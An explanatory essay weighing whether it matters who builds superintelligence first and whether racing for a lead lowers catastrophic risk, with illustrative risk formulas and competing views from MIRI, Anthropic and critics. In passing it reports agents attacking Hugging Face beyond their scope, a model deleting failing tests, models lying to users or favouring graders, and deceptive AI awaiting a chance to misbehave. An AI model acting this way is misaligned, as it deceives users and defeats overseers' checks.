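# Does it matter who builds advanced AI first while alignment is unsolved? The case for and against racing for a lead

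## The two questions and how they fit together

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects whose AI models are among the most capable. Several expect their work to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system would do what its makers intend. Some developers conclude that they must stay at or near the front so that less careful rivals do not decide how the technology is developed. Critics answer that a lead does not make the outcome safer, because a system nobody can control is about as dangerous whether its developer is careful or reckless.

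The dispute involves two separate questions. Does the chance of catastrophe depend on who builds superintelligence first? And does a developer make catastrophe less likely by hurrying to be first? Someone can believe that the builder matters enormously and still think that hurrying makes everyone less safe, though people often treat a yes to one question as a yes to the other.

### Alignment and misuse

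An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its developers intend, even when it could act otherwise unobserved. Developers cannot write that property directly into the software. They produce a modern model by repeating one optimisation step over an enormous amount of computation, then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, distinguishes goal alignment, whether the AI tries to accomplish its task, from value alignment, whether it holds to general principles when instructions conflict or a situation is unlike its training. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents respected a rule against manipulating humans, but did other things that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training.

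Alignment is *unsolved* in that nobody has a method known to keep AI systems aligned once they are more capable than the people overseeing them. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have still become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer in *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman yet.

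Researchers expect alignment to get harder because current methods depend on a judge. During training, people or other AI systems score a model's behaviour, and the scores shape the model. If the judge misses a wrong answer, training can reward it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap in ability between a system and its overseer widens, as they write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans. OpenAI's main check has been reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

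*Misuse*, by contrast, is serious harm that people do on purpose through a system that obeys them. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two dangers by whether the adversary is the user or the AI, and they count as misuse only what goes against the developer's wishes. The argument over good and bad builders needs a wider definition, because a company's owners or a government could themselves order an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that a catastrophe of this kind seems to require a sufficiently aligned system, since a would-be dictator needs an AI that follows his orders.

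Misalignment and misuse overlap. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off the developer's computers, and an agent trained to do harm might go well beyond what its operator wanted. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the focus on rogue AI misplaces the danger, which comes from the raw power that superintelligence would confer. It still helps to keep the two dangers separate, because they depend on different qualities in a developer.

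### What makes a developer good or bad

People who call a developer "good" usually mean some mixture of its intentions, competence, governance and willingness to stop. Intentions mostly affect the risk of misuse, because they determine what the owners would do with an obedient superintelligence. Competence mostly affects the risk of misalignment. Governance affects both, because a board or regulator with real power can block an unsafe launch and can also keep a chief executive from using the system for private ends. Willingness to stop matters most for a developer that means well but does not know how to align its system, because nothing else on the list would help it.

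A *safety-minded developer*, the "good lab" of the debate, is one that makes sacrifices to reduce catastrophic risk. Anthropic claims to be one. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends heavily on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of Anthropic's next model, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The delay is a real but modest sacrifice. The promise to stop is much harder for outsiders to weigh, since it depends on what the company comes to believe.

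Some differences in safeguards against misuse are already measurable. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper whose argument for an American lead benefits from the comparison, cites a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round refusals, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The test measures what users can make a current model do, and it gives little information about whether a superintelligent successor would stay under control.

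### The risk from a single developer

Let m be the chance that a developer's superintelligence escapes control, with catastrophic results, and let u be the chance of catastrophic misuse if it does not escape. Misuse can only happen in the remaining share of cases, 1 − m, so the total risk from that developer is

R = m + (1 − m)u

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. In the pessimistic pair, nearly every attempt at alignment fails, whoever makes it. In the hopeful pair, care makes a large difference. The misuse figures are the same in both.

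| Illustration | Developer | m | u | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Careful | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Pessimistic | Reckless | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Hopeful | Careful | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Hopeful | Reckless | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The risk gap, G, is the reckless developer's R minus the careful developer's R. It is about 0.04 on the pessimistic numbers (0.0425 before rounding) and 0.56 on the hopeful ones. A controllable system is ten times as likely to be catastrophically misused under the reckless developer, but this adds little to G on the pessimistic numbers because a controllable system is very unlikely. If both developers had the same m, G would be (1 − m) times the difference between their values of u, and it would approach zero as m approached 1.

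This arithmetic underlies the *equal-danger claim* that, while alignment is unsolved, catastrophe is about equally likely whoever builds superintelligence first. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts m near 1 for everyone, arguing that no engineer alive today understands these systems well enough to do better.

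Alignment being unsolved does not by itself establish that. With no known method, m could be 0.95 or 0.2, and informed people disagree by about that much. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records views that loss of control is anything from implausible to likely enough to take seriously, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, finds the risk "very elastic to how much people try", meaning the world's effort as a whole. If the same holds for single developers, the risk differs widely between a careful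 one and a reckless one.

### When racing lowers the risk

A *lead* is the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capabilities. *Racing* means choosing the pace of development mainly to build advanced AI before a rival does. Racing doesn't guarantee a lead, and a developer can have one without racing, for instance because its rivals are short of chips.

Suppose that the careful developer would be first with probability p if it did not race. Racing raises that chance by q, and it also raises the risk by k whoever wins. The total risk is then

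without racing: p × R(careful) + (1 − p) × R(reckless)

with racing: (p + q) × R(careful) + (1 − p − q) × R(reckless) + k

Subtracting the upper line from the lower leaves k − qG, so racing lowers the total risk only if qG is greater than k. The starting chance p cancels out, so the result depends on how far racing shifts the odds, whatever they were at the start.

If q is 0.2, again an illustrative value, racing gains 0.2 × 0.0425, or less than 1 percentage point, on the pessimistic numbers. On the hopeful numbers it gains 0.2 × 0.56, or about 11 points. In the pessimistic case, almost any side effect of racing would cancel the benefit, and the risk stays above 95% with or without racing. The decision that matters then is whether anyone builds superintelligence at all, and the formula assumes that someone does.

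There are good reasons to think k is above zero. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would probably leave less time, money and people for alignment work, and make the United States and China more secretive and less able to cooperate on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a state that expects to lose might start a war to prevent its rival from winning, a harm that belongs to neither m nor u. Even Amodei grants that being ahead "accelerates the field". He says his "Race to the Top" means competition that pushes developers to match one another's safety practices, not a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running both races and inducing others to do the same.

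Racing would erase the whole eleven-point gain if the careful developer had an even chance of being first without a race and the haste raised m by 14 points for both developers, from 0.20 to 0.34 and from 0.60 to 0.74. However, some alignment research requires studying advanced models, so slowing down would also delay part of the safety work. Pachocki notes that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI. To the extent that he is right, k is smaller than we would estimate from the lost months.

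The condition also assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome. That is reasonable if its builder gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, superiority large enough to dominate all others. Without one, the reckless developer may build its own superintelligence some months later and still pose much of the same risk, so coming first is worth less than qG. A fixed k also leaves out how rivals respond to each other's choices, which race models with strategic players describe.

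### Companies and countries

The people asking whether a company should race are mostly AI developers and their critics. Pachocki writes that OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned because it saw no other way to be at the frontier and influence how advanced AI affects the world. Governments and their advisers ask whether a country should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project, and the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls winning the race imperative. Anthropic also takes part in the national debate. It estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

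The two questions can have different answers because every term in the condition can differ between companies and countries. Two American companies are subject to the same laws, so the gap in u between them may be modest, while someone who fears automated repression by an authoritarian state will see a much larger gap between countries. (If m is near 1 everywhere, neither gap matters much.) A company that races may only overtake another from its own country, which does little for that country's position. The side effects also differ, since war and failed diplomacy enter k mainly when states race. And a country can lengthen its lead without speeding up, by slowing its rival with measures such as export controls on chips. Anthropic contends that a long lead of this sort would reduce the pressure to skip safety measures, which a neck-and-neck race would increase. If so, a lead and a race have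 opposite effects on k. That helps explain how Amodei can call for slower development among companies and still insist that authoritarian states must not be first.

Who counts as reckless also depends on which country is judging. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that people answer any proposal for caution by saying "they" will rush ahead, and that "they" means China to Americans, the United States to the Chinese, and both to Europeans and Indians. A government may also count its own subjugation as a catastrophe and its rival's as a success, whereas the condition qG > k treats a catastrophe as the same for everyone.

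*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the people working on these problems into those who want international coordination to stop the race and those who want the transition to go well even if the race cannot be stopped, and it notes that one can support both. Views on whether it matters who leads are more varied. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it makes no difference, because everyone dies whoever wins. Amodei holds that a developer near the front can pull the rest of the industry towards better safety practice. Another argument for leading is that it gives a careful developer time for safety work before a rival catches up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because rivals may hold back if offered cooperation. People who fear misuse more than AI escaping control think that the builder's character matters most once systems reliably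 obey. Common Dreams reports that the American legislators Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, whoever builds it.

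## The case that the builder's identity does not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The "anyone" in their title includes the most careful company in the field. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, which ties each step to a chapter of the book, gives an argument with four premises:

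1. Training does not reliably give an AI system the goals its makers intend.
2. People would normally need a lot of trial and error to solve a problem like this.
3. Nobody gets to correct the first failure with a superintelligence.
4. Today's AI engineers lack the scientific understanding that could take the place of trial and error.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a developer's good intentions and care hardly change the outcome.

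### Why they expect care to fail

Training rewards behaviour, and many different sets of goals can produce the behaviour that earns the reward. The book compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. The book argues that if an AI's goals emerge this haphazardly, the builders have no way to pass their own values on to the system.

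Engineers often cope with poor theory by building something, watching it fail and fixing it. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses space probes to explain why he thinks this won't work for superintelligence. NASA designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. After that, the lander could not receive the update that would have undone the mistake. A misaligned superintelligence would leave its developers in a similar position if it could stop them from retraining it or switching it off.

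Testing beforehand helps, but it didn't prevent the loss of Mars Observer. NASA lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because propellant vapours had leaked and built up in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness. Ground tests could not reproduce those conditions exactly. Yudkowsky accepts that developers learn from smaller failures along the way, but he writes that the founders of a shoe company get only one try at launching it, even though the company gets many tries at making a good shoe.

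Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the AI industry is nowhere near as competent as the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded. Physicists understood the reactor well, and its operators had careful safety manuals, though they neglected them. AI engineers have no such manual because nobody understands the inside of a model well enough to write one.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of the book's online supplement, describes a case where care did work. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in 1942. A chain reaction grows once the neutron multiplication factor (the average number of new fissions each fission causes) passes 100%. Fermi raised it to 100.06% and stopped. The margin between a useful reactor and an explosion was about 0.65%. Fermi, Leo Szilard and their colleagues knew the limit because they had worked out the rules beforehand. An equally cautious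 team without the theory would not have known when to stop.

Chernobyl fits the argument less well. *Anatomy of a Meltdown*, American Scientist's review of Serhii Plokhy's history of the disaster, describes design problems that Plokhy connects with the Soviet government's budget priorities and overconfidence. The reactor's chief promoter had persuaded officials that it was no more dangerous than a samovar. A commenter in the discussion of *Irretrievability* says, without giving a source, that at least two people had calculated in classified reports how the reactor could explode, and that the authorities thought the technical fix too expensive. If that is right, the builder's character mattered a great deal at Chernobyl, since a less complacent ministry could have paid for the fix. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, because their point is that AI developers have no equivalent report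 explaining how their systems could fail.

### A prize that nobody gets to use

In *Aligned to whom?*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the question of whose values a superintelligence should have is moot while nobody can put any particular goals into an AI. They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". Its creator would not own it in any useful sense, they argue, because it would take over the planet. On their view, m in the formula for a single developer's risk is so close to 1 that u, the chance of misuse, hardly affects the result.

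They also think that believing in a prize is itself dangerous, because a government that expects the winner to decide the future has a reason to race. They advise leaders to decide now whether to rush ahead, and to decide what to do with a safe superintelligence later, if anyone ever learns to build one. When that time comes, they suggest building an AI that pursues what all living humans would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. One attraction of this proposal is that it gives nobody a reason to build the AI first.

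The claim that there is no prize for winning holds only if alignment almost always fails. Under the optimistic estimates in the previous section, a careful developer keeps control of its AI four times out of five, and its owners then have a powerful system that does what they ask. A government that believed those estimates would have good reason to care who won.

### Three strengths of the equal-danger claim

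People can mean different things when they say that it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence, and the weaker claims need fewer of the four premises.

| Version | What it asserts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical risk | Catastrophe is equally likely whoever is first | All four premises, strong enough that nearly every attempt fails |
| Too small a difference | Care lowers the risk, but not by enough to justify racing | Failure is irreversible, present science lets care help only a little, and racing has costs that exceed the gain |
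| A difference that racing uses up | Care could lower the risk a lot, but developers who race leave too little time for it | Safety work takes time, and racing removes it |

*Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* claims that the risk is identical whoever builds the system, but equal ignorance about alignment is not enough to support that claim. Suppose the careful and the reckless developer each had a 50% chance of losing control. With the same misuse figures as before (0.05 and 0.50), the total risk would be about 53% for the careful developer and 75% for the reckless one. The builder would still matter unless both developers were equally likely to misuse a system that obeys them.

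Yudkowsky sometimes argues that the builder's identity makes only a small difference. In the comments on *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's online statement of its position, he called it "moot" whether Anthropic gets two extra years to test its ideas. He doubted that even two-thirds of the company's solutions would carry over from systems that are safe to test to one that could kill its developers, and thought two-thirds would not be enough anyway.

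With about eight billion people alive, even the pessimistic gap in extinction risk of roughly 4 percentage points comes to some 340 million lives in expectation. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a critic of the book who wanted people to pursue even a 1% reduction in risk, and replies that small gains are worth taking only if they don't mean giving up a better opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares see that better opportunity in an international halt, which they think "might not even be all that hard". Anyone who thinks a halt is hopeless has much less reason to dismiss the 4 points, but would still have to show that racing adds less risk than it removes.

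Someone can reject most of what Yudkowsky and Soares say and still believe that racing uses up the advantage of having a better builder. This version of the argument accepts that the builder matters and objects only to the rush. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz says racing obviously uses up some valuable time, but he leaves open how much time and how valuable it is. He also says he is highly uncertain how hard alignment will be.

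### Whether "unsolved" means equally unsolved

Yudkowsky argues that even careful developers would probably fail, and compares their task to raising a dragon in a city. Whatever they learn from the harmless baby has to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down, even if the dragon takes ten years to grow. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research objected that conditions always change between a test and the real thing, yet a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The risk depends on which conditions change. He thinks the frightening case is an AI that secretly acts against its developers, because they would see no problem until a takeover was likely to succeed.

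Yudkowsky answered with a numerical example. Suppose two dozen things change between the systems developers can safely test and the first one that could kill them. If the developers notice early signs of twelve changes and anticipate six more, the remaining six will surprise them.

He meant this to show how even attentive people could fail, but the same set-up can give a rough idea of how much care helps. Suppose that a more careful developer reduces the surprises to three, that each surprise has the same independent chance of being harmless, and that one harmful surprise is enough to kill everyone. The percentages are again illustrative.

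| Chance that a surprise is harmless | Success with six surprises | Success with three surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 53% | 73% |

If surprises are nearly always fatal, care gains almost nothing and the equal-danger claim is about right. If half of them are harmless, a careful developer who faces three has a 1 in 8 chance of success, and a careless one who faces six has a 1 in 64 chance. Both will probably fail, but the careful one is eight times as likely to succeed. Care is therefore still useful when success depends partly on luck, because a careful developer needs less of it. This calculation assumes that the surprises are independent. If a single cause, such as a deceptive AI, made them all harmful at once, facing three would be no safer than facing six.

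We can't tell from historical analogies which row is realistic. Having only one try makes failure permanent, but it doesn't make failure likely. Yudkowsky's other example of a project with one try is the Maginot Line, the border fortifications that France built before the Second World War. Germany got around them by going through the Ardennes forest. As a commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out, Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked.

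The two sides disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will still hold for much stronger ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects to learn a lot through experiments and trial and error. He also thinks training is more like animal breeding than like evolution. Breeders choose the traits they want and can keep checking the results, and he thinks that friendly humans who carefully bred their own successors for friendliness might keep succeeding even as those successors became far more capable than people today. If training is like breeding, it matters who does it and how closely they check the results. One critic of *The Problem* reckons that a takeover would be about a third as likely if developers had three years with roughly human-level AI before superintelligence arrived. In the discussion around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone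 Dies* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill takes the rival view that the risk of an AI takeover is perhaps 1–40% and that many measures would each help a bit. Unless the risk is close to the bottom of that range, a careful developer could do much better than a reckless one.

None of these people has measured how much the risk depends on who builds superintelligence. The four premises give good reason to expect high risk from any builder. But the risk is equal for all builders only if present alignment knowledge is nearly useless for superintelligence. It is much harder to show this than to show that the knowledge is inadequate.

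### Noticing failure and stopping

A careful developer might also see that something has gone wrong and stop. This helps only if a warning appears while the system is still weak enough to restrain, and the company acts on it. One commenter on *Irretrievability* places much of their remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, because it could catch an otherwise fatal failure while developers can still recover from it. Yudkowsky doubts that companies would act. In his exchange with Shlegeris, he noted that Anthropic's Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code failed instead of rewriting the code, and asked where the worldwide halt was.

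Anthropic's commitments give only partial reassurance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company's current safety policy abandons its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. The plan Amodei published in September 2026 committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but made any real slowdown depend on other companies and governments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). In November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which went further because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else.

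Even a developer that reliably stops can't lower the risk much alone if a reckless rival is close behind, because the rival then builds advanced AI first and the world faces the risk the careful developer wanted to avoid. Stopping helps if the rival stops too, or is far enough behind for the careful developer to learn something useful in the meantime.

### Amodei's reply about dice

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the choices of the people who build and govern AI affect the odds of disaster, and that the right ones can make the risks very small. He said people had long imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster, which he thinks is fundamentally wrong. He added that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If so, a careful developer could also lower the risk from its rivals' systems,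 a benefit that the formula for a single developer's risk doesn't include.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he doubts that doing the work well and with moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* he writes that Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problem, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" if they can't.

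Mowshowitz's doubt is close to the point of the Chernobyl comparison, which is that being careful does little good if a developer has no working method. Amodei concedes part of this. In September he wrote that Anthropic still understands only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, according to Infobae. But one of the choices he lists is holding a model back when something looks wrong, which a developer can do without understanding the model. Yudkowsky and Soares want every developer to hold back. So they and Amodei agree that people's choices determine the risk, but they disagree about whether there is any safe way to build superintelligence soon. Amodei says he believes there is, but he would need to show that Anthropic's methods will still work on systems far more capable than the ones it has tested.

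### Whether a careful developer can do more harm

Some critics think a careful developer makes things worse by joining the race. It may bring superintelligence sooner by adding talent and money to the field and giving its rivals a competitor to catch up with. Calvin points to Anthropic's in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson asks why an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, would make everyone safer if it came first from "the supposed good guys".

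A careful developer may also make building advanced AI seem respectable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's January 2026 essay, Mowshowitz accuses him of posing as the sensible middle while dismissing more worried people as quasi-religious. He also accuses Amodei of narrowing the range of actions the public will consider. If the company best known for its fear of AI says that others will go ahead regardless, legislators may conclude that a halt is unrealistic.

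The earlier formulas could not capture this charge because they assumed that somebody builds superintelligence. Let b be the chance that anybody does, so the overall risk is b × R. Suppose b is 0.80 if the careful developer stays out, which leaves the reckless one to be first, and 0.85 if the careful developer takes part, in which case it always wins. On the pessimistic numbers, taking part raises the overall risk from about 80% to 81%, so the careful developer does slight harm even though it wins. On the hopeful numbers, taking part cuts the risk from 64% to 20%. The charge is therefore strong for people who already think the risk is nearly the same whoever builds superintelligence. For people who think care makes a large difference, it is weak unless the careful developer's participation makes superintelligence several times more likely.

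Olson quotes Anthropic's answer that slowing down could "leave everyone less safe" if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related case against what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). He supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, he argues, survival will depend on people who take alignment seriously working inside the companies that build superintelligence, so persuading them to leave would make survival less likely. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks that relying on these people as a fallback would work at least 90% of the time if done really well. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a complete exodus would damage the fallback,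 but he isn't sure that a few departures would.

A resignation can also draw attention to the danger. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Coxon's post had nearly 150 million views when Olson wrote, though views don't show how many people it persuaded. Both men were probably taken more seriously because of their work at Anthropic, so the respectability that critics say helps the company build superintelligence also helps its employees warn against it.

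## The case that leading gives influence over safety norms

Anthropic's leaders think that a careful company near the front can change how its rivals build AI. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) writes that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Frazier also quotes Anthropic's description of its strategy as "a calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

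At first, Anthropic defended this bet mainly as a way to do better research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. By November 2026, Amodei was emphasizing influence more. He hopes that other companies will adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes and match the practices that attract talented people to it. He also expects published analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of the industry. If all this works, he argues, AI from all companies poses less risk than it would if Anthropic did not exist.

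Amodei thinks the leading company "can pull others upward with more force", although the "Race to the Top" is not a race to build AI first. He adds in a footnote that a company in second place can still pull others upward, though less powerfully. He sees a "real tension" because being ahead also speeds up the field.

### How much influence would have to achieve

The first section's condition for racing, qG > k, counts only the benefit of the careful developer winning. That developer's influence can help even if it loses, because the winner may have copied some of its methods.

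The earlier illustrations give a rough upper limit on that benefit. On the hopeful numbers, the reckless developer loses control 60% of the time and the careful one 20%. If the reckless developer copied all of the careful developer's methods for keeping control, but stayed just as likely to misuse an AI it controlled, its total risk would fall from 80% to 60%. On the pessimistic numbers, it would fall only from 99.5% to 97.5%, because even the careful developer's methods nearly always fail.

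To justify leading, we also have to compare it with following. Suppose a careful developer's influence lowers the total risk by 4 percentage points if it follows and by 6 if it leads, but leading also speeds up everyone enough to add 3 points. Leading then lowers the risk by only 3 points overall, so the developer does more good as a follower. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but they show that a company's good influence on its rivals isn't enough to justify being ahead of them.

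### Techniques that other companies can copy

Anthropic publishes safety techniques, but it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. In *Anthropic*, his reading notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak asked why other labs would take notice of those techniques.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows one way this can happen. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly for safety reasons, and developers later adopted the method widely because it also makes models more useful. Anthropic acknowledges that people still argue about whether RLHF "really" was safety research, given how much money it makes. The researchers published it years before anyone had a successful chatbot to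 sell, so a commercial lead had little to do with its spread. Rivals would need some other reason to copy a safety technique that makes a model slower or more expensive.

Outsiders can contribute techniques too. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how the lab, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, worked with OpenAI to test training meant to prevent such behaviour. Their joint work also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over what the user asked for. Apollo doesn't build frontier models, but it did need OpenAI's cooperation for this work.

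### Recruits and customers

Amodei's most specific evidence for the Race to the Top comes from hiring. He says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

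This is plausible, because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers. But it is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and outsiders can't check it without knowing what X was and what the other companies did next. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite X to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, whether or not it mattered to them, and that the rival may then overestimate its importance. Also, if Anthropic hires the people who care most about safety, its rivals have fewer employees arguing for caution.

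In 2025, several companies released models that lied to users. Many people used them anyway because they were more capable, even though customers have a selfish reason to prefer honest models. Customers are even less likely to punish the failure that worries alignment researchers most, which is a model that behaves well while it waits for a chance to misbehave. Such a model would look like a good product in everyday use.

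### How safety policies spread after 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls it the first framework of its kind and reports that other leading companies later published their own. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and promises not to release a model that is too dangerous until it has adequate safeguards.

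OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish similar frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, updated its survey of the policies' common elements in December 2025.

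This is good evidence that a practice spread, but weaker evidence that Anthropic's position was the cause. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and promoted it publicly. The British government had also asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Governments then used the Seoul summit to get promises from companies that had shown little interest in copying Anthropic. Anthropic probably made this easier by showing that a frontier company could publish such a policy and keep doing business. It didn't need the best model to do that, and in September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered stronger than Claude.

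The companies adopted the policies but did not fully carry them out. In the United States the policies were voluntary, and companies could revise their own. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The company promised that by the time it reached level 3, it would define level 4, including the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was getting close. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, but without those detailed evaluations. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also pointed out that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4, though Obsolete found them less specific than the original promise.

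Anthropic later weakened its commitments to pause as well. If rivals copy the company with the best reputation for safety, they may also weaken their commitments when it does, or at least find doing so easier to defend.

### Credibility with legislators

Frazier, a legal scholar, thinks Amodei's views on AI policy carry significant weight because Amodei has held senior positions at leading AI companies for more than a decade. Frazier also advises policymakers to stay sceptical, since Amodei has a large financial interest in the outcome.

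Anthropic has used this credibility in different ways. In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of using calls for narrow, evidence-based regulation to fight the bill, which he thought was already remarkably narrow. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a more modest California law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Amodei cites SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that spare smaller companies, because key provisions apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier notes that startups dispute this.

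Amodei's more recent positions would constrain his own company. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want complying with it to protect AI companies from lawsuits. He also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on state laws and liability.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei supports only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as rules requiring its competitors to adopt tests and audits it already carries out. Such rules would still benefit the public if the tests were good. But legislators might treat one company's practices as the most they can reasonably demand.

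Lawmakers also hear from people who don't build frontier models. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, has testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI. But unlike Hobbhahn, a frontier developer can answer other companies' claims that a rule would be impossible to follow by testifying that it already follows the rule.

### Doing safety research on frontier models

Anthropic argued in 2023 for working on frontier models, partly because some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need a capable model. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model helps to train itself by criticising its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, people would need large models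 to prove it.

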